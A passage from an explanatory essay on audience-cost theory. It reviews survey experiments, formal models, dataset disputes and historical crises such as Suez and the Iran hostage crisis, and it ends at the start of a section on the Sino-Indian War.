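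Levy and colleagues avoided this problem by including a president who promises not to use force and then does. One of their historical examples is Abraham Lincoln, who declared in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After the attack on Fort Sumter, he still denied any purpose to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June, he had moved to authorize an offensive against Southern forces at Manassas Junction.

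The experiment, run in the summer of 2014, reused Tomz's invasion story. Each of 2,226 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read one of several versions. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general. The percentages who approved of the president were as follows.

| What the president said | Did not send troops | Sent troops |
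|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 51 | 41 |
| The United States would send troops if the attack continued | 29 | 53 |

A president who threatened to send troops but stayed out scored 22 points lower than one who promised to stay out and did. A president who promised to stay out but sent troops scored 12 points lower than one who threatened to send them and did. The second result is better evidence that people care about consistency, because both presidents sent troops, so a preference for war or peace alone cannot explain the difference.

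The four figures also allow a rough estimate of how much each factor changes approval. This assumes that breaking one's word lowers approval by the same amount in either direction, and that making the threat and sending troops each shift it by a fixed amount. The figures then fit a penalty of 17 points for inconsistency, a penalty of 5 for threatening and a bonus of 7 for sending troops. Approval of the president who backed out, for example, is 51 − 5 − 17 = 29.

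On this reading, about three-quarters of the 22-point drop is a true inconsistency cost. This reading would also explain why backing out looked worse than backing in, since people would have disliked both the threat and the leader's failure to carry it out. But each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, and four numbers are too few to test the assumptions behind the calculation.

Levy and colleagues suggest other explanations for the difference. Respondents may have thought the promise to stay out applied only for the time being, so that sending troops later did not clearly break it. They were also more likely to assume that a president who went in had learned something new. The penalty for backing out did shrink when the story said that new information had prompted the retreat, with approval rising to 65%.

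### Broken word or failed policy

Levy and colleagues also asked what respondents thought of the president's competence, America's reputation, and the chance that other countries would believe the president in future. Backing out of the threat worsened views of all three by more than 30 percentage points each. These results don't show which of the three caused the disapproval, because someone annoyed with the president may answer every question unfavorably.

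When the president backed in, doubts about future American promises again rose by more than 30 points, but the share calling the president incompetent rose by only 8, and there was little sign of concern about reputation. Approval fell by about half as much as it did for backing out. This smaller drop suggests that judgments of competence matter too, because approval should have fallen by about the same amount in both cases if people had cared only about whether others would believe the country.

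Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, doubt that voters are moved by concern for the nation's reputation, and argue that earlier experiments failed to separate several mechanisms. In the usual experimental scenario, the president makes a threat, the invader ignores it and the president gives up, so participants learn about a broken promise and a failed policy at the same time. The president looks inept even to participants who don't care what foreigners think.

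In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a Duck of Minerva blog post about the findings, Nomikos says that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how the leader manages the nation's reputation, and that existing research overestimates audience costs. He also notes that North Korea had shown very little sign of taking American threats seriously, which is hard to explain if those threats visibly bound the president.

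If voters mainly judge competence, a red line binds a leader less than Fearon's theory implies. Carrying out a threat that has become foolish would not look competent, and the leader might hope that voters would soon forgive a retreat that caused no visible harm. The leader would still regret making the threat if voters took its failure as a sign of poor judgment. But fighting could not fully repair that impression, so this part of the penalty would not push the leader to carry out the threat.

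### Retreat compared with war

To know whether a leader has reached lock-in, one has to compare how much retreating and fighting would each hurt the leader. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noted that Tomz had shown that audience costs exist but had not compared them with the harm a leader suffers from going to war. This left open how credible audience costs could make a democratic leader's threats. Trager and Vavreck ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. They also studied how party loyalties and signals from the parties affect these reactions, which could make fighting less damaging for some presidents than for others.

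Levy and colleagues found 53% approval for a president who made the threat and then sent troops, and 29% for one who made the threat but did not send them. That difference is a strong political incentive to fight. However, the story ended when the troops set out, so respondents did not learn whether they won or how many of them died.

A real president has to guess how the war will go. Suppose approval would be 60% after a success and 20% after a failure, and the president thinks the two equally likely. The expected approval from fighting is then 40%, and its advantage over retreat shrinks from 24 points to 11. If the chance of success were only one in five, expected approval would fall to 28%, slightly below approval for backing down. The public would dislike broken threats as much as before, but not enough to bind the president to the threat.

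### Why voters might be right to punish a retreat

The experiments don't show whether it makes sense for citizens to behave this way. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz wondered why voters would punish a leader for a failed bluff, since bluffing is sometimes the right move, as in poker. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, answer with a model in which citizens decide beforehand how likely they are to keep the leader in office after each outcome.

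Two countries, Home and Foreign, share something worth 1. Home's leader privately learns Home's chance of winning a war, then either keeps the current division or demands a larger share. After a demand, Foreign makes an offer or goes to war. If Foreign makes an offer, the leader either accepts it, which counts as backing down, or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and Home starts with half of it. A war would cost each country 0.1, but Home's leader feels only half of Home's cost and values staying in office as much as the whole prize. If the citizens treat every outcome alike, even leaders with a 40% chance of winning make demands. Foreign knows that many of these demands are weak, so it offers only the 0.5 Home already had.

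Now suppose the citizens keep a leader who makes no demand with probability 90%, one who settles with probability 70% and one who goes to war with probability 65%. In equilibrium, only leaders with at least a 60% chance of winning make demands, so Foreign takes their demands more seriously and offers 0.7. The citizens are glad to have these settlements, but they punish leaders for accepting them because the punishment deters leaders with a lower chance of winning from making demands, which improves Foreign's offers.

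Ashworth and Ramsay prove that under the best rule for citizens, they always punish a leader who backs down relative to one who leaves things alone. This holds even if citizens are not hawks and do not care about honesty. Tomz found the same kind of gap in his survey.

But under the rule in the example, fighting is even worse for the leader's career than settling, so the rule does not push the leader toward war. The citizens chose this rule to make the leader consider the full cost of war. Fighting becomes better for the leader's career than settling only if war is costly enough. For example, if war costs Home 0.2 and Foreign 0.4, the citizens' best rule could give the leader a 90% chance of staying in office after leaving things alone, 45% after settling and 50% after war. Foreign would then offer 0.95, the leader would accept, and no war would occur.

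The model has two limits when applied to red lines. It concerns a leader who demands more, whereas most red lines aim to keep things as they are. It also assumes that citizens will stick to their rule after the crisis, when punishing a leader for a good settlement no longer benefits them. Still, it gives a second reason not to infer lock-in from the gap between staying out and backing down, because sensible voters could produce such a gap while preferring that their leader not fight.

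### From a survey answer to a decision

The experiments are strong evidence that many people disapprove when a fictional leader clearly fails to carry out a threat, but much weaker evidence that a real president would order an attack to avoid that disapproval.

Respondents rate the president soon after reading the story, when all they know about the president is the broken threat. An actual voter may hear about it months before an election and may care more about prices by election day. Voters can also disapprove of how a president handled one crisis and still vote for that president. A 22-point drop in approval could easily reduce the president's vote share by only a few points, or not at all.

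Party loyalty may weaken the effect further when the president is a real person. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf note that earlier studies consistently found that people in both parties disapprove of leaders who put the country's credibility at risk. They designed an experiment about Donald Trump because such a polarizing president might be an exception.

For audience costs to bind leaders, leaders must also foresee the punishment and give it weight. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on the public are poorly suited to showing this, and call for research on whether leaders consider the public's likely reaction when they issue a threat. A president could be bound by a mistaken belief that retreat would be ruinous, or could back down after underestimating the public's anger.

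The wording of the threat matters as well. In Levy and colleagues' story, the president says that the United States will send troops if the attack continues. The attack continues and no troops go, so the president has clearly backed down. Levy and colleagues propose testing how the public responds to different wordings of a promise, from a refusal to intervene "at this time" to a vow never to intervene under any circumstances.

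Suppose the president in the story had warned only of "consequences" for "serious aggression". If half the public saw no broken threat and imposed no penalty, and the other half reacted as strongly as Levy and colleagues' respondents did, the average penalty would fall from 22 points to 11.

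## Whether democracies are bound more tightly than autocracies

A president who abandons a public threat may have to explain the retreat to voters, while a dictator may be able to jail his critics. Fearon therefore predicted in 1994 that democratic leaders would generally face larger audience costs than autocrats, and that rivals would take democratic leaders' threats more seriously. He thought autocrats could face audiences too. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, points out that he counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among them. But unlike a democratic leader, a dictator can often control the people who might object to a retreat, so he finds it hard to put his own job at risk convincingly.

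If Fearon is right, a public red line should bind an American president more tightly than a Chinese leader. Because of the selection problem, we can't test this well by collecting cases in which leaders backed down and checking which of them suffered for it.

### Why the punished leaders are hard to find

Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have 100 disputes with the same rival. In each country, the leader would fight in 40 of the disputes and could only bluff in the other 60. A leader gains 10 from a successful bluff. A bluffer who backs down loses 40 in the democracy but only 2.5 in the autocracy. The rival loses 10 by yielding, 20 by going to war, and nothing by resisting a bluff.

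The rival cannot tell which threats are bluffs. In equilibrium, 40 of the 60 potential bluffers in each country make a threat, so half of all threats are genuine. Resisting then costs the rival 10 on average, the same as yielding. The rival yields to 80% of the democracy's threats and 20% of the autocracy's, just often enough for bluffers in each country to break even. A democratic bluffer, for example, has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40.

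| Outcome | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 80 | 80 |
| Rival yields | 64 | 16 |
| Leader backs down | 8 | 32 |
| War | 8 | 32 |

The autocracy's leaders make 32 of the 40 retreats and lose very little by them. The democracy's heavy penalty matters most in the 64 disputes where the rival gives way and there is no retreat to study. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) make the same point in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* about research on real crises, which they think tends to underestimate audience costs.

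The example also suggests that a better test is how often rivals yield to threats. The rival there yields to the democracy four times as often, and a researcher could observe that without finding any punished leaders. Most statistical studies of Fearon's prediction have used this approach, testing whether threats by democracies meet less resistance.

### The early evidence and its data

The first results favored Fearon. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, combined data on military disputes, political institutions and national power, and found strong support for his model. They also found that the balance of power affected who won, although Fearon had not expected it to once a crisis was under way. Schultz (2001), in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, found that targets were less likely to resist democracies. Gelpi and Griesdorf (2001), in *Winners or Losers?*,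 found a democratic advantage in a separate set of international crises.

Schultz explained the pattern differently. An opposition party that wants to win office will attack a reckless threat if it expects the threat to fail. When the opposition backs the government, a foreign rival has reason to think the threat is genuine. This mechanism would make democratic threats more credible even if voters never punished a retreat, so a democratic advantage would not by itself establish that audience costs exist.

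Much of this research relied on the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which is meant to record every threat or use of military force between states since 1816. Schultz measured resistance by whether the target took any military action in response, which is a crude measure of whether a threat worked. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a reactor, the target keeps it running but takes no military action, and the government drops the matter. The dataset would show no military response, just as it would if the target had shut the reactor down. A target that fired a few shots and then gave in would count as having resisted. Many entries also involve no threat at all, because a state can use force without announcing it first.

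In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) found that the datasets researchers most often used contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. They then compiled a dataset of military threats and their outcomes, and found no relationship between a country's political system and the success of its threats.

Gibler, Miller and Little found that the older data also contained many plain errors. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, they changed more than 72% of the original data and recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total. Some of these involved no military incident that met the dataset's own rules, some were part of another dispute, and 19 lacked an adequate source. In a 2016 article on the recoding, they concluded that political systems made no difference to whether targets responded militarily, and that earlier findings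 might rest largely on poor coding.

Palmer, D'Orazio, Kenwick and McManus, who work on the original dataset, accepted part of this criticism. In *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020), they agreed with about 76% of the proposed removals and mergers but denied that the changes overturned as many findings as Gibler and his co-authors believed. Gibler and colleagues replied in *The Importance of Correct Measurement* that their critics had left more than ten thousand changed values unexamined. *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, a rejoinder, defended the finding that the recoding made little difference to the main results of two published studies.

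The two sides have not settled how much the errors matter. But even error-free data on military responses would not show whether the target did what the threatener wanted. Downes and Sechser looked at threats and their outcomes directly, so their result is the most damaging to Fearon's prediction.

Despite their result, the prediction could still be true if leaders whose threats are more credible use them to demand more. An autocrat might demand one island and get it half the time, while a democratic leader demands two islands of the same value and also succeeds half the time. Their success rates would be equal, but the democratic leader would gain twice as much on average. To detect this advantage, researchers need to consider how audience costs change the disputes that leaders choose to start.

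### Estimating audience costs from behavior

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to measure audience costs without assuming that democracies have larger ones. They modeled a game between two countries and calculated how much each country would have to lose by backing down to explain its actual behavior.

Each month in the game, both countries choose between peaceful conduct, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and a war-level action such as an attack. The more hostile choice determines whether the pair begins the next month in peace, crisis or war. During a dispute, a country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent continues or escalates hostilities. The model also includes trade, relative power, the two countries' levels of democracy and the direct costs of military action. Both countries look ahead, so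 one may accept an audience cost now if it expects a long peace afterward.

The data covered 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007, and the pairs were at peace about 95% of the time. The estimates draw mainly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it backs down in them. A country that keeps standing firm against an equally firm opponent behaves as though backing down would be painful. But a country might also stand firm because it expects the opponent to back down, so Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated both sides' strategies together.

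They then asked what would change if one country's audience cost were a little larger. The table shows the share of cases in which each effect appeared, with each country in each pair counted separately.

| Effect of a larger audience cost for a country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
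| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| Long-run peace becomes more likely | 65% |

Fearon's theory describes the first two effects. The third is that larger audience costs make starting a dispute more attractive, because in the model they help the country stand firm and make its opponent more likely to concede. This is less intuitive, since one might expect a leader who dreads backing down to avoid confrontations. The third effect would help explain why comparing success rates can miss an advantage.

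The opponent's caution usually outweighs this effect. Raising both countries' audience costs by the same amount makes peace more likely in 80% of pairs. For North and South Korea, an increase of roughly two units in both countries' costs raises the chance of peace by 8 percentage points. For Lebanon and Israel, however, a one-unit increase in Lebanon's audience cost lowers the chance of peace by 10 points, because both sides start fewer disputes but those disputes last longer. All these effects are calculated within a fitted model, rather than observed after a real change in a country's audience cost.

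Democracies had larger audience costs than autocracies on average, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between a country's score on a standard democracy index and the size of its audience cost was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other features separated the countries better. The figures below are average audience costs in the model's own units, and larger numbers mean a greater penalty for backing down.

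| Group of countries | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Non-autocracies without a rival, directly elected leader | 17 |
| Non-autocracies without a rival, leader not directly elected, free press | 17 |
| Non-autocracies with a rival, such as the United States and India | 14 |
| Autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader, such as China | 12 |
| Non-autocracies without a rival, a directly elected leader or a free press | 11 |
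| Autocracies without such rules, such as Saudi Arabia | 8 |

The groups containing the United States and China are only two units apart. South Korea's audience cost is about the same as North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest this is because voters who live with a dangerous rival give their leader more freedom to avoid a costly war.

The estimates for single countries deserve some caution. Turkmenistan, a dictatorship, has a large estimated audience cost, while Bangladesh, which scored fairly well on the democracy index for most of the period, has one of just 1.9. The model also counts an audience cost whenever a country backs down first, whether or not its leader had made a threat, so the estimates may include damage to the country's reputation abroad or other losses that would have followed any retreat. The data come from the same dispute project whose coding Gibler and colleagues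 criticized, though from its files on individual incidents.

### Who can punish an autocrat

China's place near the United States in these estimates makes more sense if someone in an autocracy can punish the leader. Weeks argues that this is true of most autocracies, because most autocrats need the support of generals, party officials or relatives who could replace them. Kim Jong Il and Saddam Hussein were exceptions because they had crushed their rivals.

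These insiders have to act together, which is dangerous because an official who joins a plot that others abandon is worse off than one who stayed quiet. Weeks compares their position to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

Officials' willingness to join a plot against a leader depends heavily on the punishment for failure. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official would gain 10 from removing the leader and lose 5, through a demotion, if the attempt failed. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three. If the leader commands the secret police and failed plotters face execution, a loss of 190, the chance has to be above 95%. Few officials would be that sure their colleagues would join them, and they could not safely ask.

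Nikita Khrushchev did not have that kind of control over the Soviet Union. The officials who removed him in 1964 first won over the KGB, the secret police, and majorities in the party's two leading bodies. He had no police force of his own and did not learn of the plot in time. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterward, so they had little reason to protect him. In Argentina, members of the military junta removed three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983. North Korea's Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high offices to his relatives, whose careers depended on his survival.

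An autocrat's audience must also dislike broken threats. Weeks sees no reason why party officials should care less than voters about their country's credibility or their leader's competence, and the officials will know about the threat even if the newspapers are censored. This is plausible but is the least tested part of the argument. Researchers can survey thousands of voters but not the members of a politburo, and Weeks acknowledges that scholars know little about what such elites want.

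Finally, foreigners must be able to see that insiders could remove the leader, though they don't need to know what those insiders think of a particular policy. In the early 1960s the London *Times* was already reporting on Khrushchev's political troubles, including criticism at home for withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. Foreigners have much more trouble judging a new regime, including a new democracy, because nobody knows yet whether its leaders will obey the rules.

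To test these ideas, Weeks divided autocracies into types and looked at disputes from 1946 to 1999. Personalist regimes, in which the leader personally controls the security forces and appointments, should be least able to generate audience costs. But in a dynastic monarchy, the ruling family can remove the monarch. The percentages are estimates for a dispute over policy, with other factors held at typical values.

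| State making the challenge | Chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

When Weeks treated all autocracies as one group, target states resisted them more often than they resisted democracies, as Schultz had found. After she separated autocracies by type, stable democracies had no clear advantage over single-party, military or dynastic regimes. Personalist and newly formed autocracies accounted for most of the original difference.

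This test uses the same flawed measure of resistance as the earlier ones. If Gibler, Miller and Little are right that political systems make no difference to military responses, the disadvantage of personalist regimes may also be an artifact of poor coding. However, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, using a quite different method, estimate smaller audience costs for personalist leaders than for democratic ones. The history of coups and party revolts strongly supports the idea that some autocrats answer to insiders, but there is weaker support for the claim that rivals therefore yield to those autocrats' threats.

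### Crowds and public opinion in autocracies

Ordinary citizens can matter to an autocrat too. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued that the Chinese government uses nationalist protests to show foreign governments how resolved it is. Protests against a foreign country can turn against the government at home, especially if it then gives in to that country. Allowing them therefore commits the government by making it more dangerous to back down later. When it wants to keep room for compromise, it can stop the protests before they grow.

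Allowing protests also carries some risk from the first day, whatever the government does later, so it is partly a sunk-cost signal. Protests have an advantage over a private warning or an editorial in a party newspaper because foreign diplomats can see the crowd from their embassy windows. But if foreigners think the police could easily end the protests, the crowds will not convince them that the leadership has lost the ability to compromise.

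Survey experiments measure public opinion more directly. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), Quek and Johnston (2018), and Li and Chen (2021) ran them in China, and Smetana (2025) did so in Russia. Takei and colleagues say this work suggests that citizens of autocracies also impose audience costs, but add that without regular competitive elections, citizens' disapproval may not make a leader's threats more credible.

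Disapproval in China or Russia may still reach the leadership through protest, or through elite rivals who use a humiliation abroad as a pretext to move against the leader. Both routes are less certain than an election. A Chinese citizen angry about an abandoned threat has no opposition candidate to vote for, and an official who shares the anger may decide not to risk a career over it.

### How a threat looks from the other side

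A domestic audience can make a threat credible only if the rival knows about that audience. Takei and colleagues tested whether people in the threatened country recognize the risk a foreign leader is taking at home. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, to read about an imagined dispute set in 2035.

In the story, an unnamed Country A objects to an American military base in a neighboring country. Half the participants read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force unless the United States withdrew, and the others read that the leader made no threat. The story also described Country A as either a democracy or a dictatorship. As in Tomz's study, the researchers randomly varied Country A's motives and military strength, among other details, so that participants would not assume that a dictatorship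 was stronger or more aggressive.

Participants first judged how likely Country A was to attack if the base remained. They then learned that the United States had kept the base and that Country A had done nothing. Finally, they said whether they thought the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

| Effect of making the threat | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
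| Participants who thought an attack likely | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |
| Participants who thought the leader's own people would approve after the leader did nothing | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |

Overall, the empty threat lowered perceived approval by 28.6 percentage points. Americans evidently expect a foreign public to disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. They expected about the same disapproval in a dictatorship as in a democracy. The threat also made an attack seem more likely, by about the same amount in both.

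The experiment does not rule out a modest democratic advantage. The observed drop in perceived approval was about 3 points larger for the dictatorship, but judging from the published statistics, the margin of error on each difference between democracy and dictatorship is about 10 points. The true drop could therefore be about 7 points larger for a democracy. An advantage of 15 or 20 points would be hard to reconcile with these results.

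Participants estimated public disapproval, which is only part of what an audience cost requires. Someone might believe that a dictatorship's people would be furious with their leader but that their fury would make no difference. This doubt should show up in the ratings of how likely an attack was, because a leader with nothing to fear at home has more reason to bluff. Yet participants took the dictator's threat just as seriously as the elected leader's. Perhaps they thought the dictator did have something to fear, or perhaps they never considered the leader's position at home and took a threat as a sign that the country might attack. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

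Some of the 28.6 points may also be a belligerence cost, which does not bind a leader. The experiment cannot show how much, because no participant read about a leader who made the threat and then attacked. Takei and colleagues reasonably say that this does not affect whether outsiders notice the disapproval.

The participants were citizens, but presidents and their advisers decide how to respond to a real threat. Takei and colleagues chose the public partly because surveys of officials are usually too small to detect modest effects. They also cite Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021), who found that largely the same factors shaped judgments of a country's resolve among Americans and members of the Israeli parliament. But the Americans in that study thought democracies were more likely than other states to back down, the opposite of what Fearon's prediction implies. Yarhi-Milo (2014) also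 found that experienced leaders rely more on what they already believe about an adversary than on its latest signals. A president who has dealt with a foreign leader for ten years may pay less attention to a new threat than a survey participant who knows nothing else about the country.

### What American and Chinese leaders could signal

When an American president draws a public red line, Chinese officials can easily observe the domestic audience. They know when the next election is and can read what the president's opponents say about the threat. If Schultz is right about opposition parties, they should pay particular attention to whether the other party supports it. Support from both parties suggests that the president means it and would face criticism from all sides for retreating. If the opposition denounces the line from the start, the president can expect some voters to welcome a retreat.

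Even so, Chinese officials would have little reason to assume that the president is bound simply because the United States is a democracy. The best data on threats show no general advantage for democracies, and the American experience of rivalry may give presidents some of the leeway that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco describe. The experiment by Takei and colleagues also does not show how Chinese people interpret an American threat, since all its participants were American.

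A Chinese leader's red line is harder to interpret because its force depends on politics that outsiders see only in part. In the earlier example of the North Korean missile test, a penalty that deterred half of all bluffers allowed a threat to raise the rival's estimate of resolve from 30% to 46%. If American officials think a Chinese leader is equally likely to face such a penalty from the party elite or to face none, a threat should raise their estimate only to about 36%. A leader who really is accountable therefore loses more than half of the benefit because the Americans are unsure whether the penalty exists.

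The older studies may also place China too close to the United States. Weeks's data end in 1999, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's end in 2007, when the Communist Party was replacing its top leaders fairly regularly. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping has since stayed in office beyond two terms. Foreign officials who want to know whether anyone could punish him for abandoning a threat should look for the signs that Weeks lists, such as who controls the security services and whether senior officials owe their positions to him personally. The more power he holds over them, the less Washington can learn from his public threats about what he will do.

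He could still try to make up for this by allowing nationalist protests, which foreign governments can see. But people only protest about issues they care about. Chinese crowds have gathered over territory and historical grievances, and the government might find it much harder to get people to protest over a technical limit that few citizens have heard of.

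## What the histories of real crises show

The records of past crises can sometimes show whether a president stood by a threat for fear of public disapproval. Surveys cannot show this, although they can show that people would disapprove of a president who backed down. In *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), Schultz suggested tracing how leaders made their decisions in individual crises. Snyder and Borghard did this for several crises since 1945 and concluded that audience costs had very little effect. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, reached much the same conclusion from an older set of crises. Defenders of the theory think these researchers looked for the wrong evidence, or looked for it where it could not be found.

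### Four premises in doubt

The theory assumes that leaders want to bind themselves. Snyder and Borghard think leaders nearly always prefer to stay flexible, and cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. The study found no "committing threats", meaning threats that gave a government a new reason to fight. Leaders usually left open when, where and how they would respond. Leaders use a crisis partly to find out how much risk the other side will run, and a leader who commits before finding out may end up in a needless war.

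President Eisenhower's behavior in 1954–55 fits this account. Communist China was shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, and Eisenhower publicly hedged his threats so that American doves would support him. He later decided he needed a stronger deterrent and said the United States would use tactical atomic weapons "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". When this provoked an outcry at home and abroad, he sent an admiral to propose that the Nationalists leave the islands. China eventually backed down, although Eisenhower had been loosening his commitment.

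Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that this argument partly supports the theory. He was replying to Trachtenberg, who also holds that leaders avoid clear public threats so that domestic opinion will not constrain them. Slantchev asks why leaders would take such trouble to avoid these threats if they could back down from them without penalty. This is a fair point, but leaders have other reasons to be vague, as Slantchev acknowledges, so their caution is only weak evidence of audience costs.

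Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that American presidents often handle a crisis privately when the strategic stakes are fairly modest, giving up the extra credibility of a public threat. If so, public threats will be concentrated in high-stakes disputes, where a president may well be willing to act without added pressure from voters.

The theory also depends on citizens caring about the broken promise itself, but Snyder and Borghard think they care much more about whether the policy is good. People who opposed a war will be relieved when it doesn't happen, and people who wanted it will be angry even if the leader never promised to fight. Tomz's experiment found a penalty for breaking the promise, but the survey told participants about the promise directly, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that ordinary news coverage makes it so prominent.

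National honor raises a similar difficulty, because an insult from abroad can make citizens demand a response before their leader has said anything.

Finally, the rival must understand the leader's position at home. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is and to explain its behavior by its character rather than by the pressures on it. An autocrat might hear a president's threat and conclude that the president is aggressive without considering that voters might make it hard to back down.

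### What would have counted as evidence

Snyder and Borghard searched a database of international crises since 1945 for democracies that had threatened autocracies. The United States was involved in 54 crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. They classified the American cases by how clear the threat was and whether a show of force accompanied it, then surveyed the other democracies less formally. For close study, they picked the crises that should have been easiest for the theory to explain. Some involved a clear ultimatum. In others, officials had privately worried about being punished for retreating, or scholars had described the leader as trapped by his own words.

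The "smoking gun" they looked for was a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not taking it. They found no clear case, so they examined what each leader's critics had complained about, whether the public was already hawkish before the threat, and what the rival knew about the leader's domestic position.

The lack of a clear case in which voters punished a leader for backing down is weaker evidence against audience costs than it may seem, because such a case requires a leader to threaten a war that voters don't want and then get caught bluffing. Schultz warned in 2001 that the selection problem makes large audience costs hard to observe. Snyder and Borghard reply that a threat commits a leader only if there is some risk of punishment, and that leaders do sometimes get caught. Researchers can also study threats that succeeded. If the theory is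 right, some rivals should have given way because they saw that the leader could not retreat, and their records might show this reasoning.

In *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), Gartzke and Lupu doubt that documents can settle the debate over audience costs. A leader who makes a speech to commit himself has good reason not to record that motive, because citizens who learned of it might be less willing to punish him for backing down. Leaders may also sense, without putting it into words, that retreat would hurt them. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that a lack of written evidence is a poor reason to reject the theory. They share some of the critics' doubts, however, and are unsure whether the public usually knows enough about a crisis to impose audience costs.

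### Suez: a retreat that voters preferred

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would invade Egypt and give them a pretext to seize the canal. After Israel attacked in October, the two countries told both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal within 12 hours and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene with whatever force was necessary if these demands weren't met. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped on November 6, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars while the pound was already in trouble.

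Snyder and Borghard regard the 1956 Suez crisis as the clearest case of a democracy issuing an ultimatum and failing to follow through effectively. British voters had never liked the ultimatum. In September, 49% opposed threatening to send troops and 34% favored it. When the fighting began, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. After the cease-fire, 53% approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

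Eden's critics mostly attacked him for using force at all and for lying to Parliament about the plan with Israel. Some Conservatives objected to stopping the operation, and 15 of them abstained in a confidence vote, but they had favored a hard line from the beginning.

Fearon objects in The Monkey Cage that Snyder and Borghard wrongly take public support for a retreat to mean that there were no audience costs. His test is whether Eden regretted issuing the ultimatum, and Eden probably did. But Eden had many reasons for regret, including a failed invasion and a crisis over the pound, so his regret would not show how much of the damage came from the ultimatum. The polls also do not show how popular he would have been if he had never threatened Nasser.

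Still, the polls are good evidence on whether the ultimatum bound Eden. More voters wanted him to stop than to go on, so he had little reason at home to keep fighting just to keep his word. Even a substantial audience cost might not have changed his decision, since the American threat had made it far more damaging to continue.

Nasser does not seem to have thought that British opinion committed Eden to carrying out his threat. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but changed his mind after seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in London. Open opposition from much of the British public made Eden's threat less credible. Schultz's theory about opposition parties explains this better than Fearon's.

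### Iran: a punishment for weakness

Jimmy Carter did suffer politically after a threat failed. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. At first most Americans wanted Carter to be patient, and 65% opposed a rescue attempt. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action. On April 17, 1980 he said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A week later he launched a rescue mission but had to abort it. He took no further military action and lost the November election to Ronald Reagan.

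Snyder and Borghard think voters punished Carter for seeming weak and incompetent, not for breaking his word. The public had turned hawkish well before his April threat. Just over a week earlier, 71% had agreed that Iran's leader was making the United States look weak and helpless. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats and his actions, but pollsters never asked about one, so some voters may have held it against him without the polls showing it. It is also unclear whether he broke his word, because the rescue mission used soldiers but he described it as humanitarian and not directed against Iran.

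Any audience cost was probably a small part of Carter's trouble. He was already unpopular before the crisis, with an approval rating of 32%, and voters disliked his handling of the economy. Only 8% said the hostages were the main influence on their vote.

Iran seems to have taken some of Carter's other warnings seriously. He had threatened, partly in private, extremely grave consequences if the Iranians harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and had sent a large fleet to the region. Iran neither harmed the hostages nor tried them. Iranian officials followed the American election closely but still ignored his demand to release the hostages. Snyder and Borghard conclude that what Carter demanded mattered more than how publicly he demanded it. Iran had much less to lose by leaving the hostages unharmed than by giving them up.

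### The Sino-Indian War: who led whom

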